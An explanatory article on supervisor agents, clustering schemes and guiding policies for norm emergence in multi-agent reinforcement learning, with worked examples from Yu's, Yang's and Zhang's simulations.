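# Supervisor agents and guiding policies for norm compliance in multi-agent systems

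## What supervisors, norms and guiding policies are

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (programs, robots, sometimes people) that share an environment and make their own decisions. A norm is a standard of behaviour for such a group, such as keeping to the left, letting the westbound train through the tunnel first, or returning library books within two weeks. Some designers try to get a group to follow norms by placing a layer of supervisors above it. A supervisor is an agent that collects information from a group of other agents and issues guidance that changes what they do next.

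Yu (2018), in *The Price of Governance*, simulated a small system of this kind with a hundred agents on a ten-by-ten grid. In every round, each agent picks one of four actions and plays it against a random neighbour. Both gain if they picked the same action, and both lose if they didn't. The agent then reports its action and payoff to the supervisor of its block, in most cases a four-by-four square of the grid. The supervisor finds the most common action in the block and compares its average payoff with that of the action a neighbouring supervisor prefers. It may copy the neighbour's action, and it then sends its choice back to the agents. Agents that just played the chosen action become slower to change their behaviour, while the others become quicker to change theirs. In the run that Yu illustrates, the four actions start out evenly spread, and by step 1,000 one of them has taken over the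 grid.

The agents that report to a supervisor are its subordinates, and together they form a cluster. The supervisor sends its subordinates a guiding policy, which some papers call a guide policy, supervision policy, instructions or supervisory information. The founding experiments with this loop date from 2008 to 2019, and their agents are very small learners that store little more than a few scores for each action. The mechanisms come from those simulations, which cannot show whether the mechanisms work on today's language-model agents.

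### Conventions and prescribed rules

Driving on the left is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it benefits each driver as long as the others follow it. Bench-Capon, in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*, uses it as the classic example of a norm that needs no enforcement. Suppose that two drivers who meet each get 1 if they have chosen the same side and −1 if they have not. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two Nash equilibria (combinations of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone), all left and all right. The philosopher David Lewis built an influential account of convention on games of this type in 1969. Most theories of convention since then have also included the existence of equally good alternatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007).

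A convention can also require agents to do different things. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two cars that reach an intersection from neighbouring roads. Under "yield to the left", one driver waits and the other goes. This is an anti-coordination game, in which the payoffs of the driving game are reversed, with 1 for different actions and −1 for the same action. An agent has to learn what to do in each role rather than settle on one action, which an earlier version of the supervisory loop failed to handle.

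A prescribed rule is a stated obligation or prohibition that an agent may have a reason to break. Bench-Capon borrows an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which two machine gunners have orders to hold a position until reinforcements arrive. If both stay, they delay the enemy and may survive. If only one runs, the deserter escapes unharmed and the other dies. If both run, the enemy captures both. Each gunner does better by running, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer staying together to being captured together. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one player's payoff in each game. In the dilemma, action a means staying (in general, cooperating) and b means running.

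| Own action, other's action | Coordination | Anti-coordination | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 1 | −1 | second best |
| a, b | −1 | 1 | worst |
| b, a | −1 | 1 | best |
| b, b | 1 | −1 | third best |

In the first two columns, an established norm is an equilibrium and so sustains itself. In the dilemma, "always play a" is not an equilibrium, because each player does better by breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses this difference to distinguish conventions from social norms, but also reports an argument by Cristina Bicchieri that makes the distinction less sharp. Bicchieri holds that an existing norm changes the game. People who expect others to cooperate, and who believe that others expect them to cooperate, come to prefer cooperating, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game with a good equilibrium and a bad one. The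 argument requires agents that hold expectations about each other's expectations. The learners in the founding simulations have only payoffs and no such expectations, so a designer would have to rewrite the payoffs to change the game in this way.

The same norm can also be either a convention or a prescribed rule, depending on what the agents want. Bench-Capon describes two trains that share a narrow tunnel, with priority for the westbound one. If both trains care most about safety, the priority norm is a convention and the eastbound train waits willingly. If the eastbound train cares more about avoiding delay, the norm becomes a prescribed rule that it has a reason to break.

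### How the agents learn

Most agents in the founding experiments use Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of how well each action pays in each situation. After every round it revises one estimate. In the form that Yang and colleagues use:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · r

Here s is the situation (at the intersection, which of the two roles the agent has), a is the action it took, r is the payoff it received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each new experience changes the estimate. General Q-learning adds a term for the rewards expected from the next situation. Yang and colleagues leave it out, which makes little difference because they assign the roles at random each round, so an agent's actions don't affect which role it gets next.

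For example, a driver whose estimate for "left" starts at 0 meets a right-driver (−1) and then a left-driver (1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate goes to −0.1 and then to 0.01, so the two experiences nearly cancel. With a learning rate of 0.9, it goes to −0.9 and then to 0.81, so the driver now rates left highly because of one meeting.

An agent that always took its best-rated action might never discover a better one, so each agent has an exploration rate, the probability that it tries a different action. Yu starts the agents with a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.01, so at first they learn slowly and rarely explore. These are the two settings that Yu's supervisors influence.

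### Why agents that learn only from neighbours get stuck

Sen and Airiau proposed a model in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* to which others later added supervisors. The model's agents meet one another repeatedly, learn from their own payoffs, and arrive at a norm with nobody in charge. Enforcement or coordination without a supervising layer is called flat.

When agents meet only their neighbours, one part of the grid may settle on driving on the left while another settles on the right. Each is then a subnorm, a local convention that differs from the rest of the population's and blocks full agreement. To see why a subnorm can last, suppose a straight boundary crosses a grid where every agent has four neighbours, with left-drivers to the north and right-drivers to the south. A left-driver on the boundary has three left-driving neighbours and one right-driving neighbour, so it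 earns 0.5 on average by staying with the left and would earn −0.5 by switching. The same is true in reverse for the right-driver opposite. No agent along the boundary has a reason to switch, although all of them would earn 1 if the boundary disappeared, and agents further in never meet the other side.

A hierarchy is one of several remedies. Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen, in *Social Instruments for Robust Convention Emergence*, trace the problem to what they call self-reinforcing substructures in the network. They address it without a hierarchy, by letting agents rewire their links or observe others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *From Local to Global Norm Emergence*, dissolve the same substructures by creating new ties between agents, and account for the resources each tie requires.

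Having more possible actions makes coordination even harder. Two agents that choose at random between two actions match half the time, and their average payoff is 0. With six actions, they match one time in six, and the average falls to about −0.67. Most early attempts then fail, and an agent learns little from a failure about what to do instead. Different neighbourhoods also have more rival conventions to settle on.

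Coordination is also harder when some conventions are better than others. Yang and colleagues include a coordination game with high penalties. In its three-action version, two agents that both play a, or both play c, get 10 each, but if one plays a and the other plays c, each gets −30. Two agents that both play b get 7 each, and b against anything else gives 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, a earns about −6.7 on average and b about 2.3. Cautious learners therefore drift to b and stay there, so the whole population can settle on the worse convention.

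The obvious alternative to flat learning is a single controller that directs every agent. Yu illustrates the choice with a king who can either govern each subject personally, which takes enormous effort, or leave the districts to themselves and see the kingdom fragment. A single controller has to communicate with every agent, which may be infeasible in a large or fast-changing system. Supervisors are a compromise because each one sees more than any subordinate does but deals with only one cluster, and gets information about the wider population from neighbouring supervisors.

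### Where the idea came from

The loop began as a way to help agents in a large network learn faster, rather than to establish norms (Zhang, Abdallah and Lesser, 2008, *Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Automated Supervision*). Learning in such networks is slow because each agent has a vast number of possible strategies to search and the other agents keep changing theirs. Zhang and colleagues modelled their system on human organisations. Subordinates send up reports, summarised so as not to swamp the supervisors, and supervisors send down rules and suggestions. A rule is a hard constraint that forbids an action in a given state. A suggestion is a soft constraint that makes an action more or less likely, and a subordinate can override it. They tested the method on allocating tasks across a network. The same group published a follow-up paper in 2009.

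In 2015 Yu and colleagues applied the scheme to norms, in a framework where supervisors issue "guide policies" and subordinates adjust their learning and exploration rates in response. The framework handled only coordination games. Yang and colleagues reintroduced the rules and suggestions of 2008 and also covered anti-coordination and high-penalty games. Yu's 2018 paper then examined how large a cluster should be, which depends on the "price of governance", a combined score for the coordination lost through decentralisation and the overhead of central administration. The work appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2019 as *The Price of Governance*. The literature is small and its authors overlap. Sandip Sen, for example, co-wrote the flat model, the study of self-reinforcing substructures and the 2018 paper with Yang.

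*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) distinguishes two strands of research on norms. The norm-emergence strand treats norms as regularities that arise from repeated local interaction. The other strand, normative multi-agent systems, treats them as explicit rules with obligations, prohibitions and often sanctions. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) sets out a life cycle for this second strand in which somebody introduces a norm and agents become aware of it, reason about whether to adopt it, and pass it on. Researchers in this strand seldom consider whether most of the population ends up following the norm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes hybrid designs in which agents start with predefined norms and develop them further through interaction.

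Supervisors that check an agent's actions against written norms grew out of the work on explicit rules. Supervisors built from language models developed separately, from work on building teams of such models. Neither kind derives from Zhang's hierarchy, even where the diagrams look alike. Some ideas do pass between the fields. Shymanski and colleagues, for example, cite a 2025 experiment in which populations of language-model agents spontaneously formed shared conventions, though they also warn that such agents behave inconsistently in social simulations.

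### Three ways to secure compliance

A designer who has settled on a norm can make violation impossible, guide agents towards compliance before they act, or penalise them afterwards.

Regimentation means making violation impossible. In software it can be as simple as greying out the forbidden option on a menu; for the machine gunners it would mean chaining them to their guns. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, note the common view that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible. The author of a norm cannot foresee every circumstance, and sometimes there is a good reason to break it. Other norms, such as the two-week limit on library books, cannot be regimented. Grossi and colleagues also describe a milder variant, which lets an action go ahead and undoes it if the result breaks the norm. If the norm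 forbids throwing a six, strict regimentation has to ban dice, while the milder variant lets players throw and cancels any sixes.

A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm, such as a fine, lost reputation or removal. It leaves the forbidden action available but makes it less worthwhile. Somebody has to detect violations and punish them, and in the literature on written norms, institutions do this. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines institutions as special agents or frameworks that monitor, enforce and maintain norms. A penalty can be too small or too large. If a violation gains an agent 2 points and the institution catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed 8 points for the agent to lose points on average. But Grossi and colleagues warn that after a very heavy penalty, nothing may be left to deter the next offence. Some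 agents will also treat any fine as a fee, as library users do when they keep a book and pay.

Guidance influences how an agent chooses without removing options or adding penalties. Zhang's suggestions, for instance, change the probability that an agent tries an action but not the payoffs, so a designer can switch the suggestions off at any time. Zhang's rules are regimentation rather than prescribed rules, because they reduce the subordinate's chance of taking the forbidden action to zero. None of the supervisors in these early experiments fines agents, although Yu's general framework would let a supervisor alter rewards.

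Guidance suits conventions well. Once supervisors have brought all drivers to the same side of the road, they could stop guiding them and no driver would have a reason to switch. With a prescribed rule, agents are still tempted to break it when the guidance stops, and an agent that learns from payoffs should go back to breaking it. Yu's second experiment comes closest to this harder case. Nine hundred agents decide each night whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if no more than 540 attend, so each would like to go while others stay at home. Supervisors send down a probability of attending, and every subordinate must shift its own probability towards that figure. Because Yu built in this obedience, the experiment does not test how agents would behave if they could gain by ignoring the advice.

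## How agents are grouped and what they report

A supervisor may be a dedicated agent or a member of the cluster it supervises. Yang and colleagues use cluster members, who play the game against their neighbours like everyone else, then collect reports and issue guidance at the end of the round. Yu places an imaginary supervisor at the geometric centre of each block of the grid and uses its distance from the subordinates to measure communication cost.

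Supervisors form a network. In the 2008 design by Zhang and colleagues, two supervisors are neighbours if a subordinate of one is linked to a subordinate of the other. On a grid divided into square blocks, a supervisor therefore deals with the supervisors of the adjoining blocks. If there are many supervisors, a designer can group them under another layer of supervisors. A mid-level supervisor reports to its neighbours on the same level as well as to its superior, so it can still make sensible decisions when no directions arrive from above. The norm experiments of Yu and of Yang and colleagues use a single layer of supervisors.

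### Four ways to divide a population

The simplest scheme would put each supervisor in charge of its direct neighbours. Yang and colleagues doubted that this would work in sparse networks, where most agents have few neighbours, so they tried four other methods.

In random grouping, the designer randomly divides the agents into clusters of equal size and picks a supervisor at random from each. The members of a cluster can be anywhere in the network, and almost every supervisor is a neighbour of every other. For example, a network of 100 agents with six links each has 300 links. If the agents are divided into ten random clusters, about six of those links run between any given pair of clusters.

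Degree grouping puts agents with the same degree (number of neighbours) into the same cluster, again with a random member as supervisor. The clusters can be very unequal in size. In a ten-by-ten grid where agents link only to those directly beside, above and below them, one cluster contains the 64 interior agents, which have four neighbours each, another contains the 32 edge agents, which have three, and the third contains the four corner agents, which have two. On a ring, where every agent has the same degree, applying the method strictly would produce one cluster and therefore one central controller.

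K-means grouping adapts a standard clustering algorithm by measuring the distance between two agents as the number of links on the shortest path between them. The algorithm picks some agents at random as centres, assigns every other agent to the nearest centre, and finds the new central agent of each cluster. It repeats the last two steps until no agent changes cluster, and the final central agents become the supervisors. Some clusters can end up with very few members, so Yang and colleagues added two limits. An agent too far from its centre moves to another cluster, and a cluster that has passed a maximum size takes no more agents.

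Kernighan-Lin grouping is a heuristic that splits a network into two equal halves at random, then swaps agents between them until no swap improves the division. To get more clusters, it splits each half again. The agent with the highest degree in each cluster becomes the supervisor. The standard algorithm makes swaps that reduce the number of links between the halves. Yang and colleagues instead describe swaps that reduce the number of links inside each half, which is probably a mistake in the description.

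The experiment compared the four methods on 100 agents playing the three-action coordination game with high penalties, with results averaged over 1,000 runs. The population reached a norm efficiently under all four. Degree grouping did slightly better than the rest. The differences were statistically significant in a t-test, although with 1,000 runs even a very small difference can be significant.

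Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the influence of well-connected agents. Once these agents share a supervisor, they agree sooner and then bring their many neighbours into line. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which agents that always play the same action bring the population to a norm faster from central positions in the network than from random ones. But the comparison of grouping methods does not isolate this effect, because degree grouping can also produce some very large clusters. In the same study, larger clusters speed up convergence, at least up to about 15 members.

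The method of grouping may matter so little because supervisors already give poorly connected agents what they lack. In the six-action version of the game, the population converged in 139 to 144 rounds, whether each agent had two neighbours or 99.

More recent designs group agents by what they can do. *Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network* (2025), a framework for teams of collaborating AI agents, also clusters agents with k-means, but based on how similar their knowledge is and how closely their past results on similar tasks agree. Clusters normally have three to five members. An agent that fits no cluster can form its own, and the system regroups agents when performance drops or a task needs other expertise.

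### What the agents report

In the norm-learning experiments, subordinates report every round. Yu's agents report their action and payoff, and Yang's agents also report their role in the game. They cannot report the other player's action or payoff because they don't observe them.

Reports are much less detailed in Multi-Agent Automated Supervisory Policy Adaptation (MASPA), a method from Zhang's group. *Self-Organization for Coordinating Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah, 2010) describes the system as alternating between two phases. In the first, each agent records its actions and rewards but sends its supervisor nothing. In the second, it reports its average reward and an abstracted state, a summary of its recent situation that leaves out rapid changes. An agent can derive this summary from the states it has visited, its current policy, or its interactions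 with other agents, for instance by averaging over time.

The test problem is task allocation. Tasks arrive at some agents in a network, and each agent either adds a task to its own queue or forwards it to a neighbour. The aim is to minimise the average time a task takes, including travel and waiting. An agent's full state consists of the work in its queue and whether a task is waiting for a decision, both of which change constantly. Its abstracted state is its average workload over the last 500 time units. The supervisor averages its agents' workloads to get the load of the whole cluster, and sends that one number to neighbouring supervisors.

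Slow-changing summaries suit supervisors partly because they reduce traffic. A hundred agents send 50,000 reports in 500 rounds if they report every round, but only 100 if they report once at the end. Delay also matters, because messages in the task network take longer the further they travel, and subordinates follow guidance until new guidance arrives. A queue's length at one moment may be out of date by the time a supervisor can respond, while an average over 500 time units is more likely to still be roughly right.

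All these designs assume that agents report truthfully. Suppose nine agents in a cluster of 16 drive on the left and seven on the right. If two of the left-drivers report "right", the supervisor counts a majority for the right and may guide the whole cluster the wrong way. It can't compare the reports of two drivers who met, because the reports don't identify the other driver. The assumption is fairly safe in a coordination game, since an agent that misleads its supervisor makes coordination harder for itself. But an agent that breaks a prescribed rule has a reason to hide it, so supervisors that rely on self-reports are least dependable for such rules.

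### Near decomposability

A supervisor that works from averages also assumes that the system of agents is nearly decomposable, an idea Zhang and colleagues took from the economist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each part. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

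Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours it is nearly even within each room, though the rooms may still differ considerably, and after several days it is nearly even throughout the building. Simon tabulates the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. The rate is zero for cubicles without a common wall, small for those on either side of a room wall, and large for those separated only by a partition. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal.

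In MASPA, a cluster's average load is like a thermometer reading for one room in a building. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature of the whole building. The comparison also suggests that the interval between agents' reports should be long enough for a cluster to settle internally, but short enough for supervisors to respond while the clusters still differ.

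If agents in different clusters affect one another strongly, a single average for each cluster hides those effects. When two such agents keep overloading each other, each one's supervisor sees only the average for the other's cluster. Simon notes that very few of all conceivable systems would be nearly decomposable, though many natural and social systems are. In an economy, for example, most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumers have strong links to nearly all of them. A few highly connected agents could likewise affect many clusters in ways that a supervisor could not see from the averages.

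Weak links between clusters can prevent a population from settling on one convention. Yang and colleagues varied how often two equal groups of agents interacted with each other. One norm spread through both groups when the probability of meeting someone from the other group was above 0.2, but below that the groups settled on different norms in some runs. The success of random grouping also suggests that near decomposability matters less for conventions than for tasks. A random cluster ignores who interacts with whom, but it gives the supervisor a fair sample of the population, which helps when everyone needs to adopt the same convention. In task allocation, no single action is right for all agents, so a supervisor needs information about the particular agents that burden one another.

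### Agents that form their own hierarchy

In MASPA as first published, a designer had to fix the clusters in advance. The 2010 version lets supervisors form them by negotiation while the agents learn. They try to bring strongly interacting agents together, using a measure that Zhang and colleagues call the gain of interactions. For an agent k that forwards tasks to an agent j, it is:

g(k, j) = p(e) · Σ p(s | e) · V(s)

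Here e is the event that k sends j a task, and p(e) is its probability, which j estimates as the share of its incoming tasks that come from k. The sum is over the states s that j may then be in, each with probability p(s | e), and V(s) is the reward j can expect in that state. The reward is minus the time a task takes, so it is negative. Suppose k sends half of j's tasks, and j is then usually so busy that a task takes 40 time units. The gain is 0.5 × (−40) = −20. If another neighbour sends a tenth of the tasks and each takes 15 units, the gain for that neighbour is 0.1 × (−15) = −1.5.

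The clustering method uses the absolute value of the gain, so it tends to put j in the same cluster as k when the gain is large, whether it is negative or positive. A large negative gain means the agents interact often and coordinate badly, so they most need a common supervisor. In other problems the gain can be large and positive, which indicates good coordination that a supervisor should preserve. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the gains, weighted by the importance of each agent's reward, add up exactly to the performance of the whole system if no two agents ever affect a third at the same moment.

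Every agent starts as its own supervisor. In each round of negotiation, supervisors advertise the subordinates on the borders of their clusters, along with the interaction strength the cluster would lose by giving each one up. A neighbouring supervisor calculates how much its own cluster would gain, subtracts that loss, and bids for the agents with the largest positive difference. The advertising supervisor accepts the best bid. For example, if a border agent's interactions have a total strength of 20 with the bidder's cluster and 5 with its present cluster, moving it adds 15 to the total interaction strength within clusters.

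Each transfer raises the total, so the process eventually stops, though possibly at a local optimum. A maximum cluster size prevents all the agents from joining the same cluster. Each cluster chooses a supervisor from among its members to minimize communication overhead. Because interactions change as agents learn, the supervisors negotiate again after each round of guidance, while their subordinates gather data for the next report.

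Zhang and colleagues tested this on a grid of 324 agents. Under "side load", tasks arrived at a small block in the middle of each side, and under "corner load" they all arrived in one corner. In both cases the incoming work was nearly 90% of the agents' combined capacity, so they had to spread it widely. The table gives averages over ten runs, and a dash means the system did not settle.

| Organisation | Time per task, side | Settled at, side | Messages per task, side | Time per task, corner | Settled at, corner | Messages per task, corner |
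|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisors | 33.47 | 13,000 | 5.81 | – | – | – |
| Fixed clusters of 9 | 29.09 | 10,000 | 6.04 | – | – | – |
| Fixed clusters of 36 | 29.30 | 8,500 | 6.16 | 44.94 | 12,500 | 11.26 |
| Self-organised clusters | 28.98 | 6,500 | 6.59 | 42.87 | 10,500 | 11.41 |

Self-organisation mainly made learning faster. Under side load, the system settled in half the time it took without supervisors, but sent about 13% more messages. Its time per task was hardly better than with fixed clusters, and the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The self-organised clusters averaged 14.5 members under side load and 25.3 under corner load, so their size depended on where the work arrived.

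The small fixed clusters failed under corner load, where a narrow view misled some supervisors. Some supervisors of overloaded clusters had neighbours with even higher loads, so they judged their own clusters to be lightly loaded and sent guidance that made their subordinates' learning worse. The clusters of 36 avoided this, but their averages hid detail and combined agents that had little to do with one another.

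In newer systems, a learning algorithm can group the agents. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated battle in which agents formed groups by flank, although the training did not specify grouping by position. Links were dense within groups and sparse between them, much as in Simon's table, and the groups rebalanced as agents were eliminated. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that language-model agents formed shallow hierarchies without assigned roles in tests with 4 to 256 agents. Models below a certain level of capability, however, worked better with a fixed structure.

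## How a supervisor turns reports into a policy

A supervisor has to reduce its cluster's reports to guidance it can send back. In the simplest method, the supervisor counts votes to choose a single action as the guidance. *Hierarchical Learning for Emergence of Social Norms in Networked Multiagent Systems* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2015) introduced this method, and Yu reused it for the grid experiment in *The Price of Governance*.

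### Counting votes and comparing results

In every round, the supervisor records the number of subordinates that chose each action in one table and their average payoff in another, entering a zero payoff for any action that nobody chose. It proposes the action that the most subordinates chose and breaks ties at random.

Suppose a cluster of 16 agents with four possible actions sends in these reports:

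| Action | Agents that chose it | Earned 1 | Earned −1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.14 |
| b | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| d | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.00 |

The supervisor proposes action a, which has seven votes. Action b had a higher average payoff, perhaps because its four players are next to one another on the grid, but the supervisor does not use average payoffs to choose among its own cluster's actions. It uses only the average for a, 0.14, to measure how well its proposal is doing.

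The supervisor then picks a neighbouring supervisor at random. Suppose the neighbour proposes c, which earned its players 0.6 on average. The supervisor drops its own proposal and copies the neighbour's with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (u_y − u_x)))

where u_x is the average payoff of its own proposal, u_y is that of the neighbour's, and β sets how much the difference counts. The formula comes from evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when players imitate more successful ones. If the two proposals pay equally well, p is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the neighbour's lead grows. Yu and colleagues set β to 0.1. In the example the neighbour leads by 0.46, so p is 0.511. The supervisor therefore sends its subordinates c with a probability of 51% and a with a probability of 49%.

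This is close to a coin toss. Payoffs in this game lie between −1 and 1, so two averages can differ by at most 2, and p always stays between 0.45 and 0.55. Even a supervisor whose agents all coordinate perfectly would have a 0.45 probability of copying a neighbour whose agents all fail to coordinate. With β at 10, the supervisor in the example would copy c with probability 0.99. Yu describes the resulting policy as the most successful behaviour in the neighbourhood, but at the published setting success hardly affects the choice.

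Such weak selection does little harm in a plain coordination game, where all the conventions are equally good and a higher average only means that a cluster is closer to agreement. It may even help to break up subnorms. If one cluster has settled on action a and its neighbor on action c, each supervisor sends out the other cluster's action in about half of the rounds, so agents that had no reason to reconsider keep receiving guidance that conflicts with their choice. But supervisors recount the votes every round, so a copied action lasts only if the subordinates adopt it, and which convention wins depends largely on chance.

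The effect of β also depends on the size of the payoffs, which range from −30 to 10 in the high-penalty game. If one supervisor's proposal averages −30 and its neighbour's averages 10, the supervisor copies its neighbour with probability 0.98. If its cluster has settled on a convention that pays 7 and the neighbouring cluster on one that pays 10, the probability is only 0.57. With the same β, supervisors are therefore very likely to replace a disastrous proposal with a good one, but only slightly more likely than not to switch from a good convention to a better one.

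### Why a vote can settle on the worse convention

In the three-action version of that game, the heavy penalty when a meets c lowers the average for action a against random partners to −6.7, while the safe action b averages 2.3. As the agents drift towards b, it wins the votes, and the comparison between supervisors adds to the drift. At those averages, a supervisor proposing action a has a 71% probability of copying a neighbour proposing b, compared with 29% in the other direction.

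More actions make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues tested a six-action version with four conventions worth 10 points and two worth 7. Against a random partner, an action from a 10-point convention averages −13.3 points, while one from a safe 7-point convention averages 1.2. The 2015 voting method settled on one of the 7-point conventions.

In Yang and colleagues' own method, the Hierarchically Heuristic Learning Strategy (HHLS), the supervisor keeps a Q-value for each action in each role instead of holding a vote. It updates the Q-value with every report, using the same formula as the agents. The learning rate starts at 0.99, which makes these Q-values very unstable. For example, a Q-value that starts at 0 ends at −29.6 after reports of 10, 10 and −30, but at about 10 if the −30 comes first.

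The supervisor then adds a bonus to each Q-value:

FMQ(a) = Q(a) + f(a) · r_max(a) · C

Here r_max(a) is the highest payoff that any subordinate earned with the action in the current round, f(a) is the share of the action's players who earned that much, and C is a weight. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced the frequency maximum Q-value (FMQ) heuristic for agents that cannot observe one another's actions and lose heavily when they fail to coordinate. Such an agent cannot tell whether a bad payoff came from a bad action or from a partner who chose something else. The bonus credits an action with its highest payoff, weighted by how often the action earns it.

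Suppose three subordinates play action *a* and report 10, 10 and −30, and three play action *b* and report 7, 0 and 0. The table uses the plain average instead of the Q-value, so that the order of the reports doesn't matter, and sets C to 2.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Reported payoffs | 10, 10, −30 | 7, 0, 0 |
| Average | −3.3 | 2.3 |
| Highest payoff | 10 | 7 |
| Share that earned it | 2/3 | 1/3 |
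| Bonus | 13.3 | 4.7 |
| Average plus bonus | 10 | 7 |

The average is higher for b, but the FMQ value is higher for a. One agent received the −30 because its partner played c, which would stop happening if the whole population settled on a. The average lowers a's value as if such losses would continue, whereas the bonus in the FMQ value outweighs the loss.

### How far optimism can be trusted

With these reports, b stays ahead unless the weight C exceeds about 1.3. Yang and colleagues give no value for C in their list of parameter settings. In *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat used a weight of 10 and found that success depends on choosing the weight well. In their two-player game with payoffs of 10, 2, 0 and −100, agents with the FMQ heuristic found an optimal combination of actions in all 500 trials, while ordinary Q-learners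 did so in 64%.

Optimism is most useful before a safe convention is established. Once every b-player earns 7, the bonus for b is 7C, and the bonus for a is larger only if a succeeds more than 70% of the time. The two successes out of three in the example would no longer be enough. A population can still switch to a if, by luck, the only two agents that try it meet each other, since every report on a is then a 10. HHLS improves the odds by starting the agents with an exploration rate of 0.93, so the early reports cover all the actions. At the rate of 0.01 in Yu's grid experiment, a cluster of 16 agents would try something other than its preferred actions only about once in six rounds.

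A supervisor is also better placed than a single agent to use the heuristic. If partners choose at random among three actions, an agent that tries a has one chance in three of meeting another a-player. A supervisor with five a-players in its cluster has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success in the same round. Without a success, the highest payoff may be negative, which turns the bonus into a penalty. If every a-player in the cluster earned −30 that round, the supervisor subtracts 30C from the value of a.

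HHLS supervisors count only the current round, which avoids another weakness of the original heuristic: it compares successes with the whole history of an action. If an agent first succeeds with an action on its fiftieth try, the action's success rate is one in fifty, however promising it now is. In a game related to the high-penalty one, with a constant exploration rate of 0.1, Matignon and colleagues found that the original heuristic reached the best outcome in only 23% of trials. HHLS subordinates still have this problem because they apply the heuristic to their own full histories.

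Random payoffs are harder to handle because the best payoff on record may have been luck. Matignon and colleagues tested FMQ agents in a game where every combination of actions paid one of two amounts at random, and the agents found the best combination in 21% of trials. A noisy version of the high-penalty game, used by Yang and colleagues, shows why. Two agents that coordinate on a earn either 12 or 8, and two that coordinate on b earn either 14 or 0, with equal probability in each case. The averages are still 10 and 7, but the bonus is now 6C for a and 7C for b, so b has the higher total once C exceeds 3. HHLS nevertheless reached a 10-point convention in this game. Either its weight was fairly small or other parts of the method compensated for the misleading bonus.

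### Blending values between supervisors

Optimism cannot choose between a and c, which are equally good. If half the agents play a and half play c, they average −10, far less than they would get from b. The supervisors must therefore agree on one of the two, and in HHLS they move towards agreement by blending their values. The intended formula is:

E(a) = (1 − p) · FMQ_own(a) + p · FMQ_neighbour(a)

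The supervisor calculates p separately for each action, using the copying formula with FMQ values in place of average payoffs. The 2018 paper prints the supervisor's own value in both terms of E(a). As printed, E(a) would always equal that value and the neighbour would have no influence. *Accelerating Norm Emergence*, which contains the first version of the method, by Yang, Meng and colleagues, has the neighbour's value in the last term. This must be the intended formula in the 2018 paper too.

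Because p grows with the neighbour's value, the blend is weighted towards the higher of the two values. If a supervisor values a at 10 and its neighbour values it at 30, then with β at 0.1, p is 0.88 and the blended value is 27.6, compared with 20 for an even split. If the neighbour's value is −10 instead, p is 0.12 and the blend is 7.6, compared with 0 for an even split. Good results for an action therefore spread between clusters more easily than bad ones. This suits a game in which failures mostly come from poor coordination, but in a noisy game it would also spread lucky results.

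Blending keeps more information than copying. Copying supervisors exchange only one action and its average, while HHLS supervisors exchange a value for every action, so an action that comes second in both clusters can end up first in the blend. In the original version, the supervisor picks its exchange partner at random. In the 2018 version, it is more likely to pick a neighbour whose cluster has closer ties to its own. The supervisor then standardises the blended values and converts them into rules and suggestions.

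### Learning a rate instead of an action

In Yu's bar experiment, a version of the El Farol bar problem, 900 agents choose whether to go to a bar that holds only 540, so a supervisor can't usefully recommend the same action to all of them. The supervisors, which Yu calls governors, therefore have to learn what probability of attending (the attendance rate) to send to the agents.

After each night, the supervisor collects the share of its cluster that went and the cluster's average payoff. It uses Q-learning to estimate the payoff from each of 50 rates, spaced 0.02 apart. It also compares results with another supervisor and may copy that supervisor's rate. If it doesn't, it sends out the rate with the highest estimate, except that with a probability of 0.01 it tries a random one. Here the supervisor itself explores, whereas in the grid experiment only the subordinates do.

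The best common rate is a little below the 60% that the bar can hold. If 900 agents each go with a probability of 0.6, independently, average attendance is 540, which is the bar's limit, and attendance exceeds that limit on almost half of all nights. At 0.58, this happens on about one night in ten.

With several supervisors, each has trouble judging its own rate. Suppose there are nine clusters of 100 agents. A supervisor that raises its rate from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only about 20 agents to the crowd, so its cluster's payoff depends mostly on the other 800. If the bar is too full that night, the supervisor lowers its estimate for whatever rate it was trying.

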